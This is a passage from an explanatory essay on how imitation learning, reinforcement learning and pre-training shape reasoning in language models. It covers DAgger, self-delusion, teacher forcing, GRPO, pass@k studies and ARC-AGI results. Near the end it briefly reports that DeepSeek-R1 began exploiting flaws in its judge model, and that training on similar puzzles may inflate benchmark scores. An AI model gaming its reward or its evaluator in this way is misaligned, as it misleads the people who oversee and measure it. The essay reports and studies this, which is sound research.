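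The number of extra mistakes then grows with $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within three steps, the 100-step task costs about 3 extra mistakes instead of up to 100. Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the learner's own situations, which may be harder to keep low. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in a racing game and at playing *Super Mario Bros.*

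DAgger is still imitation, because the expert supplies every correct action, but the learner's own behaviour determines which situations it learns about. Pre-training can't work this way, since the people who wrote the text aren't available to correct a model's drafts. But in later training, a larger model can act as the expert. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates text and a teacher model scores its tokens. The last stage of DeepSeek-V4's training used this method.

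Foster and colleagues' theorem seems to leave little reason for this extra work. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, offer one, which is that real teachers make mistakes. Suppose a good expert takes a random wrong action with probability $\eta$ at each step, and the learner wants to do as well as that expert would without the slips. Sriraman and colleagues prove that learning from recordings alone can take a number of demonstrations that grows roughly as

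$$(1-\eta)^{-H}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps. With a 1% slip rate, this factor is about 2.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000. Almost every long recording contains a slip, and what comes after it may show little about what a faultless expert would have done. If the learner can instead ask the same unreliable expert about its own situations, the number of rounds needed grows at most with $H^2$.

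The experiments showed the same difference. In one, the teacher added 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and made an error 20% of the time. In another, a model whose output was made much more random than usual solved school mathematics problems. On both tasks, learning from the teacher's comments on the student's own attempts worked much better than copying the teacher. With a reliable teacher, the two methods worked about equally well.

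*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used the original idea to train models that fix bugs in real software. A student with 4 or 8 billion weights and a teacher with 30 billion took turns working on the same bug. The teacher did most of the work at first and gradually withdrew, but it recorded what it would do at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made of real bug reports, the smaller student solved 27.3% of the problems and the larger one 29.8%, compared with 23.4% and 26.2% for on-policy distillation, the best of the alternatives. Students trained by copying or by RL also did worse, although the RL students practised on only 293 tasks, compared with 2,338 for DAgger.

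### Treating a guess as evidence

A model that learns by imitation can also go wrong because the person it copies knew something it doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls the result self-delusion and illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from recordings of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened the right box, but the recordings don't show how the expert knew.

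A model trained on these recordings correctly learns that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. But in its training data, the prize was always in box 1 when the expert opened it, so the model predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, even though the true probability is still one half.

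For an observer, the expert's choice $a$ really is evidence about the prize's location $\theta$, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta \mid a) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)$$

The model's own choice says nothing about the location, so the last factor should be left out:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta)$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ means that someone set the action from outside instead of observing it. A model that conditions on its own output as if it had observed it can become more confident without new evidence. Suppose the recorded experts are right 90% of the time, and the model starts with even odds on two answers. After it guesses one, it puts the odds that the guess is right at 9 to 1. If it repeats the guess and counts the repetition as a second expert agreeing independently, the odds become 81 to 1.

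This supports Sutton's view that an action and an observation are different kinds of thing, even if both are tokens. It also affects much ordinary text, because writers usually know more than they write down. A doctor's notes may give a diagnosis without including the X-ray that led to it. A model continuing such notes can guess a diagnosis and then write the rest as if somebody had seen the X-ray.

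The problem doesn't arise if the model's input includes everything the expert used to make the decision, and rich input can come close to this. With the X-ray in the input, the model's diagnosis adds no further evidence about the patient, so the two formulas agree. Ortega and colleagues also show that training can teach a model to handle its own actions correctly if it gets a different error signal for them than for recorded data.

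### Learning to experiment from recordings

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a passive learner can find out what causes what, despite the problem of self-delusion, if the recordings it learns from teach it how to run experiments and it can later run some itself.

The learner was trained on a system of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every round. In each round, an expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. The expert was then told which variable to make as large as possible, and it used its findings to choose the best action. The learner trained only by predicting the expert's actions, with no rewards and no chance to try actions itself.

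In the training rounds, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the main influence on E, and the learner had to make E large. It ran the experiments, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. It matched the expert's choices much more often than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had produced the largest value of E. In another version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered, and the learner correctly experimented on combinations it had never seen an expert test.

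Lampinen and colleagues also tested the language model Chinchilla, without any fine-tuning. When its prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, it could apply the strategy to new cases. Explanations also helped the trained learners generalise correctly from training data that would otherwise have been completely ambiguous about which feature of an object mattered.

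These results are consistent with Ortega and colleagues' warning because the two experts started with different knowledge. The expert with the boxes already knew the answer, so copying its choice without its knowledge was useless. Lampinen's expert began each round knowing no more than the learner and acted only on what the learner could also see. Text includes both records of someone finding something out, such as laboratory notebooks, and records that mostly give the results, such as encyclopedias.

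The experiments had simple rules, practically unlimited training data and an expert who always tested the relevant variables. Choosing what to test in a laboratory is much harder. But the study refutes the general claim that a learner trained only on other people's actions can't learn to discover causes for itself. The learner stored what it discovered in its memory of the current round, and its weights didn't change, so the study doesn't show whether it could go on learning this way for years.

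### Playing better than the people it copied

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used chess to test whether a model can outperform the players it imitates. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to predict game transcripts from the website Lichess, each consisting of the moves and the result. The models were not given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. Each model was trained only on games by players below a certain rating.

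Chess models trained on games by players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both played at about 1500. A player with a 500-point advantage normally scores about 95% against the weaker player, so the improvement over the 1000-rated players was large. The models' ratings are estimates from 300 games per model against a chess program, and a model lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

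The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. At temperature $\tau$, the probability of each move becomes

$$p_i^{(\tau)} = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model chooses each move as often as the players did. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always chooses the most likely move. Suppose that in some position, 40% of players find the best move and the others make six different mistakes, 10% each. The model plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% of the time at 0.5, and almost always near 0. No individual player has to be this good, because the players' mistakes are spread across different moves, which leaves the best move as the most common choice.

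Zhang and colleagues prove that, in an idealised setting where each expert contributes equally to every situation, a model that copies the experts exactly can't beat the best of them at temperature 1, because its average reward is the average of theirs. It can beat the best expert when sampled at a low temperature. The same reasoning applies to experts with different strengths, such as one who knows chess openings and another who knows endgames, if each plays at random in the rest of the game.

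Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated below 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. One would expect this if weaker players mostly play sensibly and lose through occasional blunders.

The model trained on players rated below 1500 did not outperform them. Their games were less varied, which probably left fewer individual mistakes to average out. If most players misunderstand a position in the same way, choosing the most common move preserves the misunderstanding. Zhang and colleagues stress that their models removed errors and did not show new abstract reasoning.

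The theory also assumes that the model meets the same situations in use as in training, which is why it doesn't contradict Sriraman and colleagues' discouraging result about unreliable experts. A vote works well in a position that many people have faced. In a long task, the recordings may contain very few examples of what to do after a thousand steps without a mistake, too few for a vote to work well.

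### Seeing too much of the answer

The problems so far mostly concern what a model trained by imitation does with its own output. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) shows that training can fail earlier, so that the model never becomes a good predictor. During pre-training, a model predicts each token from the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written something else. This method, called teacher forcing, can reveal too much of the answer.

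One example is a route-finding puzzle. Several roads lead out from a central town, and each runs through a series of villages without branching. The model gets the name of the town, the name of a village at the end of one road, and a shuffled list of the connections between neighboring places. It has to list the whole route from the town to that village.

Only the first choice is difficult, because the road doesn't branch after that. The puzzle is easy to solve by starting at the destination and tracing the road backwards. But when a model trains on the correct route, it sees the first village before it has to predict the second. It can find each later village by looking up which one follows the previous one, a simple operation that an induction head could perform.

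Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious signals. Once the model has learned the cheat, nearly all the tokens are easy to predict, and it can learn to plan only from predicting the first village. To predict that village, it has to get the entire backward search right. If the search has five stages with ten possible operations at each, only one combination in 100,000 works, and an almost-correct combination earns no credit.

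The models did no better than guessing on new puzzles of the same form. With five roads, they chose the right one about 20% of the time, even though they had learned to reproduce their 200,000 training examples perfectly. This was true of transformers trained from scratch, a pre-trained GPT-2 and Mamba, a network with a different design. When given a wrong first village, the models almost always followed that road to its end, which confirms that they were using the cheat.

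Several changes to the training show what went wrong:

- When the models had to write the route backwards, starting from the destination, they learned to solve the puzzle. Each step was then easy, and none needed planning.
- When the researchers hid the earlier part of the answer behind meaningless placeholder tokens, some models learned to solve the easier puzzles. Without the cheat, they had to look ahead. On most puzzles, though, this made training too difficult. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also notes that the method did not work consistently, while accepting it as evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.
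- Other theoretical work shows that next-token prediction can learn problems with many steps if the training text shows the result of each step before the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan say their result doesn't contradict this, because their training text never showed the backward search.

This failure differs from compounding error. A program that checks a model's work and makes it try again can correct a good predictor's occasional mistakes, but here the model has no good plan for the program to recover. The two problems can also combine. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes how a model that never learned the crucial early token gets it wrong in use, which can lead to a series of further errors.

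Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but haven't tested, that something similar happens with stories that open with a conflict and explain its backstory later, because the writer has to decide on the backstory first. The puzzle leaves out most of what makes ordinary text useful, including notes, worked solutions and discussions in which people plan before they act. The failure is most likely to matter where text presents a finished result without the search that produced it, as published proofs often do.

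### Which limits remain when copying isn't the last stage?

None of these proofs shows that a copier can't reason. Most of them compare a copier with its teacher, and a copier that matched a good enough reasoner would reason well too. The strictest limits also depend most on the learner having only recordings. When the learner can get feedback on its own attempts, the exponential penalty for learning from unreliable experts disappears, and the $\epsilon T^2$ bound shrinks to $uT\epsilon$.

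RL also trains a model on its own attempts, so it addresses the same mismatch without needing an expert who knows the right action. It can expose self-delusion too, because a model that guesses a box and then acts as if it were certain will sometimes get the frog and a lower reward. A learner that can find better moves and see them win isn't limited to its teacher's level. AlphaZero, for example, became stronger than any human player without copying human games.

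The limit Rohatgi and colleagues proved is harder to remove. It also applies to some methods that train on the learner's own attempts, if those methods still copy an expert token by token. Their theorem doesn't cover RL, because RL has a different aim, but RL won't produce a good solution either if the network is too small to represent one.

RL may not be enough to solve the route-finding puzzle. With five roads, a model that guesses reaches the right village in a fifth of its attempts, so RL has some correct answers to reward. But rewarding the correct road gives the model little more information than showing it the correct first village did in ordinary training, and the model would still have to discover the whole backward search at once. If it sometimes wrote out part of the search before answering, RL could make it do so more often. A model is much more likely to write out these steps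 if it has already read text in which people work backwards from a goal.

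## Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability or bring out what was already there?

Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already does at least occasionally. Some researchers conclude that it mostly makes models more reliable at things they could already do. Others have used it to train models that solve problems their base models almost never solved. The results depend on the kind of problem, how many attempts the base model gets, and what it learned in pre-training.

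### From a reward to a change in the weights

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a useful example because its developers applied RL directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the method. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded answers that were correct and that kept the reasoning separate from the final answer. GRPO then compared each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

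$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

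Leaving out some limits on how far the model can move in one step, training then changes the weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of answer $i$. Pre-training uses the same expression with every $A_i$ equal to 1 and with text from other writers. In RL the model writes the text itself, and failed answers count against the tokens in them.

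Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a mistake that the model later corrected. Sutton's methods assign credit more precisely. In the example he gave Patel, a chess player who captures a piece becomes more confident of winning, and that increase immediately reinforces the capture. PPO, an older RL method for language models, trains a second network to estimate partway through an answer how well it will turn out. Guo and colleagues avoided PPO because the second network is usually about as large as the model, and because it is hard to predict from a partial solution whether the final answer will be right.

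Over 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers got much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. But its pre-training text had included a lot of mathematics and code, and some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think this text let the base model produce plausible solutions to select from during reinforcement learning.

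The small amount of information in the rewards supports this view. The model generated about 5.3 million answers during RL. If each was marked only right or wrong, the marks contained at most 5.3 million bits, which is less than a megabyte. Pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens. The model could therefore learn very few new facts from RL, although a small amount of information may be enough to change which of its existing methods it uses.

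### Why the starting point matters

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts on average to earn one reward. If it succeeds once in a million tries and writes 512 answers per step, the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote, it gets a reward about once every 2,000 steps. If it succeeds 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 answers contains at least one success 93% of the time.

A network with random weights would succeed far less often than once in a million tries. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its chance of writing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. AlphaZero could start from random play because Go allows at most a few hundred moves each turn, and one side wins every game a program plays against itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, make a similar comparison and conclude that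 RL on language would be nearly impossible without a pre-trained model.

Two models that start with similar success rates can also gain very different amounts from RL. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) trained two base models with 3 billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores. After 250 steps of identical training, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

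Before RL, Qwen was more likely than Llama to check its results, abandon failing approaches, set itself smaller goals and work backwards from the target. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits and then repeated the RL, it did as well as Qwen or better. It did equally well when all the example solutions were wrong, provided they showed the same habits. When the examples were the same length but filled with meaningless placeholders, it scored about 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. Further pre-training on web mathematics selected for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

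This is good evidence that the habits caused the difference, because the researchers changed the habits and kept the RL the same. However, they tested only small models on one game. The results also show one way imitation and RL can work together. Llama learned how to search by copying examples, including searches that failed, and RL then made the successful kinds of search more common.

### What happens with hundreds of attempts

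Researchers often test whether RL adds anything new with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. For a problem that a model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. RL raises its success rate on one to 60% and lowers it on the other to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 30%. But the base model had about a 92% chance of solving each problem at least once in 256 attempts, so average pass@256 falls to 50%. The RL-trained model is much more useful to someone who samples one answer per problem, but it can now solve only one of the two problems.

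Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on tests of mathematics, code and problems that include pictures. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base or fine-tuned models they started from overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows how the results of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed with more RL on competition mathematics.

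| RL steps | Practised problems, pass@1 | Practised problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on new ones, while pass@256 kept falling on both. The early losses in pass@256 were small. In a comparison of six RL algorithms, pass@256 on new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, so some slightly beat the base model's 69.1%.

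On AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The base model could have guessed some answers, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed questions that the model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and the base model still solved more of the rest. They also read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems on which they reached a clear verdict. The results on code are harder to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test.

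Wu, Xuan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *The Invisible Leash* (2025). Across the models and tests they examined, the questions that models solved only before RL outnumbered those they solved only after it.

Imitation did better on this measure. When a model learned from long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the finished version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, its pass@k was higher than the base model's at every $k$ Yue and colleagues tested. One would expect the opposite from Sutton's view that learning from experience goes further than copying. But DeepSeek-R1 had been through a lot of RL, so the model trained on its solutions was copying some of what DeepSeek-R1 had learned from experience.

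A high pass@256 is also of limited use without a way to check answers, because a user can't pick out the one correct solution among 256. And improvements on single steps compound over long problems. Suppose a solution needs ten steps, and a base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If RL raises the success rate for each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. The base model could already produce each step, but in practice it would never have produced the whole solution. Tests on problems that the base model can solve in a few hundred attempts would miss this kind of gain.

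### When the range of solvable problems grows

Newer experiments most often match Yue and colleagues' result, but there are clear exceptions. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on 48,000 mathematics problems and tested it on other tasks with up to 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. But pass@1024 fell on many mathematics tests. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training reversed the direction of the change on one coding test.

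They also compared the methods the two versions of the model used on 240 questions. The average number of different methods per question, counted over equal numbers of answers, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. Yet 12.7% of the RL-trained model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. For example, on a coding question about finding where one pattern occurs close to another, the base model always compared the occurrences directly, while the RL-trained model used binary search, a much faster method, in 11 of its 16 answers.

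That doesn't prove RL invented any of these methods. A method that the base model used in 5% of its answers would have a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that RL could widen the range of problems a model can solve just by changing how often it chooses each method. Suppose a base model uses method A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%. If the training problems reward B and C but not A, the model might end up using B 90% of the time and C 10%. It would then be ten times as likely to solve a new problem that needs C, but unable to solve one that needs A. This would also explain why the same training helps on some tasks and harms performance on others.

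Longer RL training might change a model more. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with only 1.5 billion weights for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. During RL, a model's attempts at a problem tend to become too similar for it to learn much from comparisons between them. To counter this, the researchers made the model's answers more random during training and penalised it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. Since that penalty eventually held back improvement, they periodically replaced the reference copy with a newer version of the model.

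Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Some of the gain on puzzles came from learning to put the answer in the required format, which the original model often failed to do. The model made little progress on some harder kinds of puzzle. The report gives average scores but no pass@k, so it can't show whether the original model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. According to Cheng and colleagues, other work on prolonged training, known as ProRL, found that the training widened the range of problems a model could solve, mainly where the model had solved few at first.

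### Combining known skills

The best evidence that RL can add something new comes from tasks that combine skills a model already has. Yuan and colleagues tested this in 2025 with invented functions that change a string of letters. One function might reverse the string, and another might double its last letter. A model that knows both has to work out the result of applying one after the other. RL-trained models succeeded on new combinations that the base model couldn't handle. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses the same kind of task and reports that RL after fine-tuning substantially improved performance on combinations of different lengths.

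*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that when a model had already learned the separate skills, RL gave it an advantage that remained with up to 512 attempts. When the model had instead memorised examples of the combined task, the version without RL caught up within 32 attempts.

Combining skills also helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training on pairs of problems in which the second requires the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after this training and 40% after RL on single problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%. These are average scores, so they don't show how a base model would do with many attempts.

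Other attempts have been less successful. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on separate mathematical skills after RL, but struggled to combine them. When a problem needed a new kind of strategy, their accuracy was close to zero in most settings. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports better results for programs that simulate bouncing objects. The trained model could combine skills it had learned separately, but it still failed on qualitatively different motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly. The paper suggests that skills are easier to combine in programming because one can often join two pieces of code as they are, whereas combining two mathematical techniques may take a new idea.

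*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) examined the structure of a model's solutions to Countdown arithmetic puzzles. RL helped the model solve puzzles with more numbers and with arrangements of operations that it had not seen in training. The model learned to split a puzzle into two parts of similar size before it learned long, lopsided chains of operations. Some of those chains remained difficult, a difference that a single score for the game would not show.

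### What each stage contributes

Nobody can search a commercial model's training data well enough to know which skills it had before RL. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating all the data themselves. They pre-trained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 operations to solve. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

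On problems of the lengths used in pre-training, RL improved pass@1 but not pass@128. But when the RL problems took 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose both on problems of that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by as much as 42 percentage points. RL on problems that were much too hard was less effective, because the model had too few successes to learn from.

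This explains much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and coding tests, which resemble a lot of pre-training text, while the studies that found new abilities mostly used unusual tasks. Developers can also choose harder problems as the model improves, so that there are always some it can only just solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that such a curriculum can take a model beyond the limits of its base model, whereas ordinary RL gets no training signal from the problems that most need a new approach.

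In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed the setting of the problems, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school, but kept the arithmetic the same. RL failed to carry the model's skills over to the new setting when 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data used that setting. When 1% did, RL worked well even on problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training examples in the new setting had only two. The gain in pass@128 was as much as 60 points.

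But 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million, about as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. A child who can add up animals doesn't need that much practice to add up teachers. The experiment shows that RL can build long solutions from simple parts, and that a small model may need a huge number of examples to learn those parts. Larger models pre-trained on varied text may need far fewer.

The researchers also tried mid-training, in which the model learned to predict text from problems just beyond its current range before RL. With the same total compute, this combination beat RL alone by 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers added another 4 to 5 points to pass@1 on those problems.

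### Paying for good examples with computing

Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* describes RL as a way to generate training data. The developer uses compute to find attempts that pass a check, then trains the model to predict them, much as pre-training trains it to predict internet text. If a model succeeds once in 100 tries and each try takes 10,000 tokens, it writes a million tokens on average for each good solution. The mathematics of GRPO largely supports this description, except that the model also learns from its failures, and the improved model generates the next attempts.

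On this account, developers buy solutions from human experts partly to make RL possible. A set of examples that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in a hundred cuts the average number of attempts needed for each reward from a million to a hundred. If this is right, RL can't easily end a model's dependence on human knowledge, since each new field may need its own examples.

During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw roughly 200,000 different questions and wrote about 26 answers to each, far fewer than the hundreds to thousands of attempts per task in Patel's essay. But a student who solved 20 problems a day would need 28 years to get through that many questions. Because the model had already been pre-trained, this is evidence of poor adaptation efficiency. However, it was learning to do well across mathematics, code and science at the same time, so comparing it with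 a student learning one subject is unfair.

### Can a model have a prior without a goal?

When Patel suggested that imitation gives models a good prior for RL, Sutton disagreed. He said a prior is an initial belief about what is true, so there has to be a truth to have beliefs about. In RL, he said, the right thing to do is whatever brings reward. He thinks language models have no goal, so he concluded that they can't have prior knowledge of what to say.

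This may be a reasonable description of pre-training alone, but it doesn't show that pre-training is useless once somebody adds a goal. Tolman's rats explored without any reward and used what they had learned once one was available. Sutton also accepts that people can give an agent prior knowledge, as long as the agent has a way to check it. RL with verifiable rewards supplies such a check. During pre-training, Qwen's habit of working backwards was only a common pattern in text. RL on Countdown then added a goal, and Gandhi and colleagues could measure how much such habits helped.

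The experiments therefore contradict Sutton's argument if he means that a text-trained model cannot help an RL agent. Without pre-training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero would almost never have answered correctly and earned a reward. Sutton's ideal agent also learns more from prediction than from reward, but it predicts the results of its own actions.

Sutton has a stronger objection based on the history of AI. He said that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added more scalable methods later, but that in practice this always turned out badly. He speculated that people become attached to the approach based on human knowledge. Yue and colleagues describe how something similar could happen inside a model. An attempt that differs greatly from what the model learned in pre-training will usually be nonsense and earn no reward, so RL pushes the model back towards familiar solutions.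 Pre-training makes success possible, but it may therefore also make original methods harder to find. AlphaZero, trained without human games, became stronger than its predecessor AlphaGo, but one side always wins a game of Go, whereas a model's attempts at a proof may all fail.

Most of the evidence for combining pre-training with RL also comes from mathematics, code and puzzles, and Sutton considers mathematics closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. Using RL-trained systems to prove open conjectures doesn't resolve this objection, because a proof checker already has all the rules it needs. Web agents are a better test, because an agent has to see how a page responds. They became competent only after developers built them on language models. But a web page is still mostly text, and a developer can reset it and try again.

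RL is also harder to use when no program can reliably check the result. When Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1, they used another model to judge its answers to general questions. They limited this part of the training to the last 400 steps because DeepSeek-R1 otherwise began to exploit flaws in the judge. Many real goals also take a long time to achieve. Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a company if the reward comes only after ten years. Sutton replied that it can learn to predict its chances of success and treat each increase in them as a reward. GRPO doesn't learn such a prediction, so it could not update the model until a whole group of ten-year attempts had finished.

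## How well do current systems handle problems unlike their training data?

Reinforcement learning lets developers train a model repeatedly on any problem whose answers a program can check. Sutskever suspects that this training is why models perform better on tests than in practical use. In November 2025 he told Patel that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples was a model that fixes a bug but introduces a second one. When the user points this out, the model apologises, fixes the second bug and brings back the first.

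Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best contestants in the world. The other practises for about 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. He thinks models resemble the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate more.

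This complaint concerns both out-of-distribution generalisation and adaptation efficiency, and it came from everyday experience with the models of 2025. A proper test needs tasks that developers could not have trained the model on, and a measure of how much new experience the model used to learn them.

Older evidence that language models reason shallowly is now less convincing. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. This is a weakness in recalling facts from the weights, and models could already answer in either direction when the fact was in their input. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, and scores fell by up to 65%, though far less for OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview. *The Illusion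 of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, and accuracy fell to zero as the stack grew. Ten discs take 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves. Critics replied that writing out every move mostly tests how long a model can go without making a mistake, since the same models could write a short program that solves the puzzle for any number of discs. Current models write such programs even for games whose rules they haven't been given.

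### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can raise a system's skill by giving it more practice. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. This is nearly the same as adaptation efficiency, and his series of tests, ARC-AGI, measures it more directly than a math or law exam would.

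The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the whole series of ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as filling in every closed outline, and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and solving them takes only the kind of core knowledge that Spelke attributes to infants, such as what an object is. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle.

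For years, language models were very bad at solving problems unlike their training data. Chollet, in a comment reproduced by Willison (2024), says that scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers enormously increased pre-training over that period. OpenAI's o3, which wrote out long chains of reasoning, then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but these scores came from a separate set of 100 private puzzles, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as a check on overfitting.

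According to *ARC-AGI-3*, base models still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. This result is the series' closest test of pre-training alone, and it suggests that pre-training doesn't produce this kind of reasoning by itself. Pre-training may still have contributed a lot to o3, which started from a pre-trained model. Base models also do much better on other reasoning tests when they get hundreds of attempts, but ARC scores don't count success after that many attempts.

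The second version uses harder puzzles that each take people about five minutes. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score in the 2025 contest, which limited entrants' computing, was 24%. The paper describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to each puzzle. By November 2026, the leading commercial models scored between 92% and 96%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

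ARC Prize suspects that some of that progress comes from training on similar puzzles. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After a few million rounds, the private puzzles are no longer very unfamiliar to the model, which, like Sutskever's first student, has practised on many similar problems. *ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence that something like this happened, by accident or on purpose. The puzzles reach the model as grids of numbers, and the prompt doesn't mention ARC or say which number stands for which colour. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta in its reasoning.

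### Games without instructions

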